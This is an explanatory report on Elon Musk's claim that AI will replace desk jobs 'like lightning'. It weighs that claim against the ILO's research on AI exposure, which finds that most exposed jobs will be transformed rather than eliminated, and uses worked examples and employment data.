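# Elon Musk's claim that AI will replace desk jobs "like lightning"

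## What Musk said and what the claim means

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In the autumn of 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that artificial intelligence would take over work done at a computer "like lightning", while jobs that involve handling physical things would last much longer. When the clip resurfaced in October 2026, the press contrasted it with research by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which expects AI to transform most of the jobs exposed to it and eliminate few.

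In this report, a desk job is one whose output is almost entirely information produced on a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming and much legal work. Statistics usually approximate desk jobs with the broader category of "white-collar" occupations or industries, which also includes hospital managers who spend the day on the wards. The skilled trades are manual occupations that require training, such as electrician, plumber, welder and carpenter.

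### The interview

Musk made the remark in episode *#2404* of The Joe Rogan Experience, dated 31 October 2025. About two and a half hours in, while discussing the American national debt, he argued that cutting waste would only delay the problem and that the country would go bankrupt unless AI and robots raised economic output enormously. Rogan asked what would happen to the people whose jobs the machines took, and whether they would need a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

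Musk's first answer was milder than the later headlines. He expected "a high demand for jobs, but not necessarily the same jobs". He drew a comparison with human computers, the people who once filled bank buildings and did sums on paper all day. When digital computers arrived, that job disappeared and those people had to do something else. Musk said AI was repeating the process faster, and he called it a "supersonic tsunami".

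Rogan then asked which jobs AI would create that do not exist now. Musk named none and instead listed existing ones, such as welding, electrical work, plumbing, cooking, farming and anything else that consists of "moving atoms". He reasoned that AI is still digital, so jobs done by hand will exist for "a much longer time", though AI can make the people who do them more productive. He then said the line in the clip, which *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs* (Alleyne, 2025) gives in tidied form. AI, he said, would take over "anything that is digital, which is just someone at a computer doing something", and would do so "like lightning". He added that digital computers had taken over manual calculation in the same way, but more slowly.

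When Rogan asked what numbers they were talking about, and suggested drivers and dockworkers, Musk gave no figure. He agreed that cars would drive themselves, which fits poorly with the rest of his claim because driving a lorry involves moving atoms. He then turned to desk jobs, in which people process email or answer the phone. He said these would be the first to go and "are being eliminated" already. Ultimately, he said, working would be optional. In a "benign scenario" everyone would have a "universal high income", though with a lot of "trauma and disruption" on the way.

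The full exchange is in Speak's *#2404*, a machine transcript of the episode. The transcript is rough (the software often transcribes "like" as "ai"), but it is clear enough to show that Musk gives no dates in the passage on jobs, which lasts about six minutes. He has given dates for related forecasts. He predicts that work will become optional in 10 to 20 years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, and that AI will match or beat people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*.

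### How the clip came back

The remark was in the news again on 22 October 2026, nine days short of a year after the episode. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026) picked it up from a report by the financial news site Benzinga. The headline ends with "Elon Musk Claims", in the present tense, so a reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake the year-old remark for a new forecast, but the article's first sentence gives the year.

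Other changes are smaller. The headline joins "desk jobs" to "like lightning", but in the interview Musk applied the lightning phrase to "anything that is digital" and reached desk jobs about two minutes later. The headline is still fair to his meaning. Under it, IBTimes UK credits Musk with singling out coding, but according to the transcript's speaker labels, Rogan brought up coding and Musk simply repeated the phrase about lightning. The same line says digital work "could be especially vulnerable", which is much weaker than what Musk said, because he spoke of anything digital and said "is going to".

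The first coverage, in November 2025, mostly erred towards alarm. Alleyne quoted the remark about high demand for jobs, but under a headline about a purge, and wrote that desk jobs could "soon" disappear, a word Musk had not used in the passage. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a software-written entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, titled *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement*. The entry classes the remark as a possible future hazard and mentions the lost desk jobs but not the demand for other work.

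That omission matters because Musk has recently stressed the demand for other work. Hilotin reported in *Elon Musk* that he argued at a White House event in late September 2026 that AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them. In an exchange with a reporter that Sri (2026) posted on the newsletter site Substack on 30 September, Musk returned to the example of buildings full of human computers and predicted "an evolution of roles". These remarks do not necessarily retreat from the Rogan interview, since the human computers' job vanished completely but the people who had done it found other work. Musk has used the example to make both points, and the clip includes only the first.

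### A payroll clerk's week

Much of the argument over the clip is about the meaning of a few words that headlines use loosely. The example of a payroll clerk who works 40 hours a week can make them precise. The hours below are invented.

| Task | Hours now | What AI does | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking timesheets | 12 | Does the task | 0 |
| Entering new starters, leavers and pay changes | 8 | Does the task | 0 |
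| Reconciling the totals | 6 | Could do it, but the employer wants a person on it | 6 |
| Answering employees' questions | 8 | Drafts replies, which the clerk corrects and sends | 4 |
| Settling disputes with managers | 4 | Nothing | 4 |
| Signing off the payroll | 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| Total | 40 | | 16 |

Each row is a task, meaning one activity within a job. The occupation, payroll clerk, is the bundle.

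Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks. Here the first four rows count as exposed, which is 34 of the 40 hours, or 85 per cent. This is not a forecast of job loss. It includes the six hours of reconciling that the employer has decided to leave with a person, and it would be the same if the firm had never bought any AI. The ILO's index, which sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, measures this kind of potential.

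Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, as with the timesheets. Augmentation means that AI helps and the person still does the task, as with the employees' questions. Musk's forecast uses both ideas without the names: augmentation for the plumber, automation for anyone at a screen. The clerk's week has some of each, and together they save 24 hours. (A real clerk would lose some of that saving to checking the AI's work.)

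What happens next depends on the employer. A firm with only one clerk can't easily cut the job to 16 hours, so it will probably give the clerk other work, and the job changes. At a firm with five clerks, 200 hours of work shrink to 80, which two people can handle. Laying off the other three would be displacement, meaning that workers lose their jobs because the employer no longer needs a person for the work. The firm could instead leave posts empty as clerks retire or move on, until two remain. This is reduced hiring, and it reaches the same headcount without layoffs. It hurts the people who would have got those jobs, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs. Or the firm could keep all five clerks and take on payroll work for other companies, if cheaper payroll brings in more customers.

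The example also shows why the common reassurance that AI replaces tasks, not jobs, is weaker than it seems. Three of the five jobs could go even though AI didn't do any clerk's whole job.

### Four claims in one

In his few minutes on jobs, Musk makes at least four separate claims: AI will replace desk jobs before physical ones (order), it will do so quickly (speed), it will replace whole jobs and not only tasks within them (extent), and other work will take their place (aftermath). A person could accept any one of these and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

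| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Employment falls in desk occupations, most of all in the highly exposed ones, while the trades hold up | Desk and manual work rise and fall together, or robots and driverless vehicles cut physical jobs first |
| Speed | Steep falls within a few years, at employers that use AI for their main work | Capable AI goes largely unused, or desk employment drifts down no faster than before |
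| Extent | Employers stop hiring anyone for an occupation, and the work still gets done | Headcount holds steady while the mix of tasks changes |
| Aftermath | People who leave desk work find other jobs at similar pay, and the share of adults in work holds up | Long spells of unemployment, lower pay, or a falling share of adults in work |

The claim about order is the most modest of the four, since it could hold even if the change took fifty years. Employment figures can mislead here, because a slump in housebuilding can make Musk look wrong by putting carpenters out of work, and a rise in interest rates can make him look right by hurting software companies, even if AI plays no part in either. Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI within the same industry, or better still the same firm, is more reliable than comparing office workers with construction workers.

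The claim about speed is harder to test because it has no deadline, but two details from the interview help. Musk said the change would be much faster than the one digital computers brought to manual calculation, which rules out a slow decline over a generation. He also used the present tense, and if AI was already eliminating desk jobs at a very rapid pace in October 2025, employment figures for the following year should show some trace of it. His later date, the end of 2027, is less helpful because it concerns what AI will be able to do. As the payroll example showed, an employer may keep a person on a task that AI could perform.

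The human computers support Musk's claim about the extent of replacement, but they may be too convenient a precedent because their occupation was close to a single task. Once a machine could do sums, there was no work left for them. The payroll clerk has six tasks, two of which AI does not affect. Much of the dispute between Musk and the ILO is about whether most desk jobs are more like the human computers' or the payroll clerk's. The answer may well lie in between, as it did for the five clerks, whose occupation survives with fewer than half its people, an outcome that neither "replaced" nor "transformed" describes well.

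Musk was least specific about what happens after AI replaces desk jobs. High demand for jobs is compatible with a world in which nobody needs one only if the high demand comes first, and he did not say how long the interval would be. He also did not say whether physical work, such as plumbing, cooking and farming, could employ everyone who leaves an office, or at what wage.

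## The case for fast replacement of desk work

Musk gave Rogan little reasoning for his forecast beyond saying that AI is digital and so will take digital work first. He explained more in two long interviews in early 2026, one with Peter Diamandis, who hosts the podcast Moonshots, and one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. These interviews make a much stronger case than the clip does if a few steps that he leaves out are added.

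### Why software could spread faster than machines

AI could take over a payroll clerk's job without a robot body, because everything the clerk receives and produces passes through a computer. Plumbing would require robot hands, and good ones are hard to build. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts Musk's timetable but accepts this distinction. She told the business magazine Fortune that language models suit a great many white-collar careers, while physical machines are costly and highly specialised.

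In the interview with Patel, Musk used customer service as his example. An AI that operates a computer as a person does could use the same apps as a company's outsourced call centre, so the company could change suppliers without the slow work of connecting new software to its old systems. That would remove one of the usual reasons new technology takes years to spread.

AI is also easier to copy than a trained worker. Employers have to train each new clerk, whereas a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, so even at a clerk's pace it can match four people working 40-hour weeks.

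AI can cost very little to run. Fortune cites figures from Ramp, a firm that tracks companies' spending on AI, showing that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $2.50 in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. A clerk who writes 3,000 words a day produces roughly a million tokens in a year, so generating the same amount of text would cost about $2.50. The real bill would be much higher, because an AI agent (a system that carries out a task of many steps without a person directing each one) reads and drafts far more text than it delivers, but it would still be far below a salary.

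Then there are updates. An employer who finds a better way to reconcile accounts has to teach it to each clerk, but a developer can give an improved model to every customer on the same day. If a new version makes the difference between not quite reliable enough and reliable enough, it does so for thousands of employers at once. This is probably the best reason to expect something like lightning. (Faults reach every customer just as fast.)

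Finally, AI may be speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If the speed estimate is roughly right, forecasts based on the pace of earlier years will predict AI's abilities too late.

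### One human cell in the spreadsheet

Even if capable AI soon becomes available and cheap, an employer could still ignore it. Musk acknowledged on Moonshots that there is "a lot of inertia" and that people keep doing the same thing for quite some time. He thinks competition from a company that makes more use of AI overcomes that inertia.

Musk relied more on the example of human computers when he spoke to Diamandis than he had on Rogan's show. According to a transcript by The Singju Post, he told Diamandis that one laptop with a spreadsheet can outperform a skyscraper of several hundred people doing sums. He said a spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand could not compete with a fully automatic one, and that by the same logic, companies that are entirely AI "will demolish companies that are not".

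A single human step can slow down an otherwise automated process. Suppose an insurance claim goes through ten steps and AI needs one minute for each. An all-AI insurer settles the claim in ten minutes. A rival keeps a person on one step, and that person takes four hours to get to the file and finish with it. The rival needs four hours and nine minutes in total, about 25 times as long. If customers care about speed, the rival has a strong reason to remove its last human step. On this view, using AI to assist workers is a passing phase, and Musk told Patel that amplifying the productivity of human corporations is "simply a short-term thing".

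The weak point of the spreadsheet analogy is its assumption that the machine does the person's work better. That is true of sums, where Musk complained that the person "gets it wrong a bunch of the time". But an insurer may keep a person on a claim because the AI sometimes gets it wrong, or because the law requires someone answerable for the decision. Customers may well prefer a correct answer after four hours to a wrong one after ten minutes. The argument also depends on competition, but a tax office has no competitors and a new insurer needs a licence. It therefore works best where AI is at least as reliable as people at every step and rivals can enter freely. Even in calculation, where machines were plainly better, the changeover took decades.

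### Musk's forecasts in order

In May 2024 Musk told VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that in a benign scenario "probably none of us will have a job". He put the chance of that scenario at 80 per cent and said people could still work as a hobby if they wanted to. Pringle (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* that Musk did not say when this would happen.

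In November 2025, a few weeks after the Rogan interview, Musk predicted at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which is harder than buying them at a shop but enjoyable for some people.

Musk's best-known remark of 2026 comes from the Moonshots interview, released on 6 January. Diamandis asked when all white-collar work would be gone. Musk replied that AI was "pretty close to being able to replace half of all jobs", then specified white-collar jobs, including education. He then made a stronger claim, that AI could do "probably half or more of those jobs right now", by which he meant any work with information that doesn't involve shaping atoms. The remark is usually repeated without that limit, as a claim that AI can already replace half of all jobs.

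The remark was therefore about what AI could do at a desk, and Musk then explained why inertia would keep people in those jobs. He cited no test or survey to support the figure. Fortune quoted the stronger version with its limit intact, but Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk On AI Replacing Jobs* merged the two versions, dropped the limit from that quotation, and credited Musk with some of Diamandis's words. By June, US senator Elizabeth Warren had written that Musk "sees a future where AI replaces HALF of all jobs", in a post that LampLighter (2026) copied in *Musk in 2025* on the discussion site Drudge Retort. If Warren had the January remark in mind, an estimate of what AI could already do in offices had become a forecast for all jobs.

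In February Musk told Patel he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" were not solved by the end of 2026. He meant an AI that can do anything a person with a computer can do. In August 2026 he forecast that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, in a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. Free Press Journal lists law, accounting and other professions under that forecast, but it took the list from a summary circulating on X, so Musk may not have named them. The later date need not be a postponement of the earlier one, because surpassing people is harder than matching them.

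At the White House event on 29 September, Musk promised everyone in the world better medical care than he could get, and a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job". Musk answered, "Jobs have always changed," and added that nobody wants to bring back the work human computers used to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

These statements disagree most about whether anyone will need human labour. Musk told Rogan he expected high demand for jobs, but in Paris he expected none. In June 2026 he told Diamandis that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans", meaning that machines would have met every human want (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). Three months later, at the White House, he said jobs would only change. Hilotin took him to mean that demand for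 human labour could remain strong during the transition, but the article doesn't quote Musk saying so.

The most charitable reading is that Musk expects AI to raise output and make employers want more people at first, and robots to make people unnecessary later. He described the first period to Patel using Tesla as an example. He guessed that the company's next humanoid robot, Optimus, might do 10 to 20 per cent of the human work in a Tesla factory, but that Tesla would employ more people because it would make so many more cars and robots.

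The problem is that the first period could be short. In the same interview, Musk said that firms made up purely of AI and robots would far outperform firms with people in the loop, and that this would happen "very quickly". He has also shortened his estimate of how long physical work will last. He told Rogan that jobs done by hand would last much longer than desk jobs, but in January he said that robots would be able to do surgeons' work and would outnumber them within three years, according to Fortune (2026). (Fortune's article on optional work quotes him as saying "within the decade".) If robots can operate on patients by 2029, an accountant who retrains as an electrician this year may not work in the new trade for long.

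### Universal high income

Musk's answer for people without work is "universal high income", a phrase he had already used in a 2023 conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak. He means that everyone could have whatever goods and services they want, which is much more than the universal basic income that Rogan asked about.

On Moonshots, Diamandis asked Musk how it would work. Musk said "it's not like I got this all figured out," but his best guess was that prices will drop. He reasoned that prices depend on the amount of money in the economy relative to the amount of goods and services. If money changes hands at a steady rate, prices move in proportion to that ratio. So if robots double output while the quantity of money stays the same, prices halve, and $2,000 a month buys what $4,000 used to.

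Falling prices would make people with an income richer, but they wouldn't help a payroll clerk who has lost the job and has no other income, because the clerk couldn't buy anything even at half price. So falling prices can't replace wages unless people who earn nothing are given money or the goods themselves. Diamandis pointed out that somebody has to have the money to buy all this output, and asked whether governments would tax companies' profits and hand them out. Musk replied by advising people not to save for retirement, since in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter".

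Musk said that governments would try to increase the money supply faster. A government could in principle create money and pay it to everyone without raising prices if output grew as quickly, but Musk did not propose this. Not everything would become cheap. When Collison asked about land and copper, which robots cannot multiply as they can services, Musk conceded that growth would not be infinite but said it could still be enormous.

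Winning political support for a basic income may be harder than paying for it. Marinescu worries that people who have grown rich from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Fortune that even if the need for a basic income were established, finding the political will would be a separate problem. Warren's post called for a tax on AI. Musk has not endorsed a tax in any of these statements, and he predicted social unrest alongside universal high income.

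### What Musk stands to gain, and his record

Musk has a financial interest in his prediction. His company xAI is trying to build the digital human he described to Patel, and he said that success would give access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, sold shares to the public in June and made him the first trillionaire. He also wants Optimus to provide 80 per cent of Tesla's value, though Rogelberg notes repeated production delays. Investors who believe that AI will soon replace office workers have a reason to pay more for shares in his companies.

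This is a reason to be cautious about his dates, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. His statement to Rogan that physical jobs have much longer deserves somewhat more trust than his statement about desk jobs, because Musk hopes to sell millions of humanoid robots and gains nothing by telling people that plumbing and welding will last.

Musk's record on dates is poor. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed forecasts, and Musk made six of them, more than anyone else. They include a car that would drive itself across the United States in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. The list contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often he is right. His most relevant failure is his forecast of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a post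 on an anonymous blog, he predicted it for 2025 from at least May 2024, then moved the date to 2026 in December 2025. He also missed a smaller forecast, made in the Moonshots interview, that xAI's model Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. In November he was still describing it as a future model, as International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

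Some of Musk's predictions have also come true. Fan (2025), in *How Tesla is getting on with the 31 predictions*, found that Tesla had at least partly kept some of his promises about self-driving cars. For example, Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would start a paid robotaxi service in Austin that June, and it did, though with an employee in each car to supervise the driving. Much of the aerospace industry also doubted that SpaceX could land and reuse rockets, which it now does routinely.

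The things Musk predicts tend to arrive late and, at first, on a smaller scale than he said. The robotaxis came about five years after the date he had set for a million of them. A similar delay would move superhuman digital work from the end of 2027 to the early 2030s, which would still be far faster than the change from human computers to machines. The delay could be shorter because software that does desk work does not have to drive safely around pedestrians.

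### Others who expect speed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a narrower forecast than Musk's. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and argued that AI might differ from earlier waves of automation because it covers so many mental skills at once. A junior analyst who loses a job in finance may find that AI has also taken the similar jobs in consulting and law.

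That reason exposes a weakness in Musk's favourite precedent, because the human computers could move to other office work. Amodei's forecast is also easier to test than Musk's, since it specifies a group of workers, a share and a period ending in May 2030. But like Musk, he sells AI to employers and has had trouble with a forecast's deadline. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. According to the blog Intelligibberish, he explained in September that he had meant code at Anthropic, a limit missing from the original forecast.

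The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, does not sell AI and wants companies to pause or slow AI development. On 10 November 2026 it forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

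The date is close to Musk's, and the group explains how it reached it. From METR's report, it calculated that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. It then projected recent trends forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's judgement about which experiments to run has AI becoming a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. A projection based on how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

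There are some reasons for caution about this result. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, then put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. The November forecast moved sharply within three months, and the largest single cause was one report about one company. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

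The group checks its own record, which Musk does not do in any of these interviews. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario was too fast, but by much less than Musk's robotaxi predictions. The group's forecast supports the end of 2027 better than Musk's word does, but it still gives that date close to even odds and, like his, concerns only what AI will be able to do.

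## The ILO's case that most jobs will change rather than disappear

The ILO starts from the tasks people do at work, whereas Musk and the AI Futures Project start from what they expect AI to be able to do soon. The ILO's researchers scored the tasks in the world's occupations on whether generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) could perform them, then counted the people in each occupation. They found that about one job in four is exposed, and concluded that AI is more likely to transform these jobs than to replace them. The count is thorough, but the conclusion also depends on how automating tasks affects whole jobs, which the count alone can't establish.

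### How the ILO scored the tasks

The ILO published its first index in 2023 and took most of the scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. For the May 2025 version, in *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) started with scores from people instead. They worked with NASK, a Polish research institute, and used Poland's official classification of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks.

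The researchers drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks, roughly one in ten. They then asked 1,640 working people, from every major group of occupations, how far AI could automate the tasks. The survey produced 52,558 ratings, about 32 from each person and 18 for each task. With that many ratings, one respondent's odd opinion has little effect on a task's average, though a misunderstanding shared by most respondents would still distort it.

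A smaller group of international experts also gave their views and discussed the results over several rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the others' answers, and revise their own.

Finally, the researchers used this material to build an AI assistant that could predict scores for tasks nobody had rated. They ran it on the International Standard Classification of Occupations, a list of 436 occupations that lets countries compare their statistics. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), this produced scores for 3,265 tasks in 427 of those occupations, or between seven and eight tasks each on average. The ILO's headline figures are therefore based on scores that an AI estimated from human judgements.

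Harrington reports in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that many scores fell from their 2023 level because the human judgements reflected what users had learned in practice. For example, ChatGPT could help schedule a meeting or draft an email, but a person often still had to oversee the result.

*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), an ILO research brief, acknowledges that workers often misjudge technology out of fear or unfamiliarity, and that AI models may overestimate their own abilities. The survey covered only Poland, but the ranking doesn't seem to be specific to that country. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of India's graduates, compares the ILO's index with two that use American data and finds rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. These correlations measure only order, so all three indexes could rank payroll clerks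 above plumbers and still misjudge how much of a payroll clerk's work AI can do.

### From scores to gradients

Each task has a score from 0 (generative AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do it entirely). According to the ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*, the researchers then calculate the average and standard deviation of each occupation's task scores. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the average.

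Two occupations show why the average isn't enough. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Invoice clerk | Score | Estate agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying invoices into the ledger | 0.7 | Writing property descriptions | 0.9 |
| Matching invoices to orders | 0.7 | Estimating prices from past sales | 0.9 |
| Sending payment reminders | 0.6 | Answering enquiries | 0.8 |
| Querying errors with suppliers | 0.5 | Negotiating with buyers | 0.3 |
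| Chasing missing paperwork | 0.5 | Showing people round | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | Average | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | Standard deviation | 0.33 |

The clerk's five scores are all within 0.1 of the average. Squaring their distances from the average, averaging the squares (0.008) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.09. The estate agent's standard deviation is 0.33.

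The invoice clerk would probably belong in gradient 4, where most tasks in an occupation are highly exposed and exposure varies little between tasks. The estate agent has the same average but would probably belong in gradient 3, where exposure is above moderate but some tasks remain less exposed. Exposure also varies widely between tasks in gradients 2 and 1, where the averages are moderate and low respectively. The ILO has two more categories below these, for occupations with minimal exposure and for those with none.

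The spread matters because if AI writes the descriptions, the estate agent can spend more time on viewings and negotiations, whereas AI could do a good part of anything the clerk turned to. There is some evidence that this affects hiring. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) cites a study by Hampole and colleagues that used data from a US online platform. The study found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks went up, but rose with the spread.

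The average gives every task the same weight, however long it takes, and this simplification could matter a good deal. In the earlier example, AI could do or assist with four of the payroll clerk's six tasks (67 per cent), but those four fill 85 per cent of the clerk's hours. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an alternative index that weights tasks by working time. In other occupations, equal weights will exaggerate exposure, so it is hard to guess whether weighting by time would raise or lower the world total.

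### A quarter of the world's jobs

The ILO combined the scores with labour force surveys from more than 140 countries. About 25 per cent of the world's workers are in one of the four exposure gradients. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones, where far fewer people work in offices. Only 3.3 per cent of the world's workers are in gradient 4.

Clerical workers are the most exposed group, and Harrington lists data entry clerks, payroll clerks and typists at the top. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of employed women and 2.4 per cent of employed men are in gradient 4. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6 and 3.5 per cent. UN News (2025) attributes most of the gap to the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs.

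Scores for some professional work, including software, finance and media, have risen since 2023. Accountants, software developers and economists are now in gradient 3. Trade unionists at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence highlighted scores of 0.55 for economists, 0.47 for historians and only 0.36 for lawyers in EUI's *ILO Working Paper*. The lawyers' score is hard to reconcile with Amodei's expectation that AI will take junior jobs in law and finance.

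The figure of 3.3 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a share of all the work in the world, most of which Musk was not talking about. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler put about 17 per cent of employment in gradients 1 and 2, which they associate with augmentation, and about 8 per cent in gradients 3 and 4, which they associate with automation. So about a third of exposed jobs are in the gradients where the ILO's researchers see the higher risk of automation. The proportion is probably higher among desk jobs, because the lower gradients include many shop assistants and drivers.

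The proportion also depends on the country. In high-income countries, about 17 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men, or roughly one worker in seven, work in gradients 3 and 4. Musk's forecast and the ILO's conflict less than the headlines suggest. If AI replaced all of those jobs and no others, the ILO would still be right that AI had transformed most exposed jobs and eliminated a minority.

### Faster losses than gains in poor countries

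Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler published their paper for the ILO and the World Bank in March 2026. It covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. Unlike the index, it accounts for whether workers have internet access and for what people with the same job title do in different countries.

In poor countries, office workers whose jobs AI might automate are much more likely to have internet access than workers it might make more productive. In the countries with suitable data, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million workers in gradients 1 and 2, whom AI might make more productive, have no internet connection. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. In low-income countries, 72 per cent of graduates in jobs at risk of automation have internet access. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that poor countries may lose office jobs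 to AI before they gain much from it.

Using skills surveys from 46 countries, the researchers found that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work and more manual work than people in the same occupations elsewhere. For example, a secretary who spends much of the day carrying documents between offices is less exposed to AI than the job title suggests. The standard index therefore probably overstates exposure in poor countries, although the office jobs they do have are often among their better ones.

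The researchers also warn of a "white-collar bypass". In rich countries, office work brought many women into paid employment and helped young people start careers. If AI does this work from the start, poorer countries may never create those jobs. The loss would not appear in layoff counts because nobody would have been laid off, but it would be hard to describe as a transformation of existing work.

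Freelance office work shows early signs of damage. The researchers cite a study of one large online labour marketplace, where most clients are in high-income countries and developing countries supply much of the labour. It found that after the launch of ChatGPT, the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39 per cent, and the value of the contracts fell by 48 per cent. A small group of workers moved to more complex and valuable tasks. Clients can drop a freelancer much more easily than an employer can dismiss staff, so these figures may be an early sign of what will happen to ordinary jobs, or they may exaggerate it.

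### No mass layoffs in Southeast Asia

In July 2026 the ILO looked for effects on actual employment in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) puts 22.9 per cent of the region's employment, or nearly 80 million workers, in the four gradients. The highest gradient contains 3.3 per cent, the same share as worldwide, though the share is 6.3 per cent in Singapore and 0.3 per cent in Timor-Leste.

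Employment in the exposed occupations has kept growing, from about 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and 80 million in 2025. Their share of all employment rose by about 0.26 percentage points a year before 2022 and 0.23 afterwards, so the trend hardly changed. The ILO found no evidence of large-scale job losses.

Growth in the highest exposure gradient slowed after 2022, though those occupations still increased their share of employment. In the Philippines, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations fell noticeably during 2023, and young workers fared worse than older ones in several exposed occupations there and in Thailand. The ILO does not attribute these changes or the growth to AI. The region's service industries were expanding anyway, and the figures don't show how fast they would have grown without AI.

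The regional total for 2025 is also an estimate, not a count, because the latest national surveys date from between 2017 (Laos) and 2024 (Thailand and Viet Nam). It would capture almost none of any effect AI agents had on employment in 2026. The report is evidence against Musk's statement that desk jobs "are being eliminated" already, at least in Southeast Asia. It provides little evidence about his forecast, because AI use there was still at an early stage, and the ILO accepts that larger effects on employment may come once employers have fully integrated AI into their work.

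### Does transformation follow?

The ILO argues that jobs will most likely change rather than disappear, because nearly all of them include some tasks that require a person. That premise was well supported for the AI of early 2025. According to Harrington, the researchers found almost no jobs made up entirely of automatable tasks, even in the highest gradient.

But the ILO draws a conclusion about jobs from a premise about occupations, and an occupation can survive with fewer than half its people, as in the example of the five payroll clerks. The conclusion follows only if employers don't divide the remaining tasks among fewer people, or if customers buy so much more of the cheaper service that everyone stays busy. Either could be true in a particular industry, but the index doesn't model hiring or demand.

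The reason a task requires a person also matters. Suppose a better AI raises the estate agent's score for negotiating from 0.3 to 0.7. The average rises to 0.68, but the standard deviation falls only to 0.30, because somebody still has to unlock the house. In a desk job, which has no physical task like this, better AI could end the employer's need for a person to catch the AI's mistakes, though not a legal requirement that somebody be accountable. The ILO's premise is therefore most secure for jobs with a physical part, which Musk also expects to last.

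The age of the scores therefore matters. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and their survey respondents judged AI mainly as a tool that answers requests. *Who Counts as Exposed?* notes that by November 2026, AI systems could use browsers and other software to carry out multi-step work under human direction. For example, a chatbot can draft a meeting invitation, but an agent with access to the calendars can also find a time, send the invitation and rearrange the meeting when somebody cancels. A person may still have to check the result, but that takes much less time than arranging the meeting.

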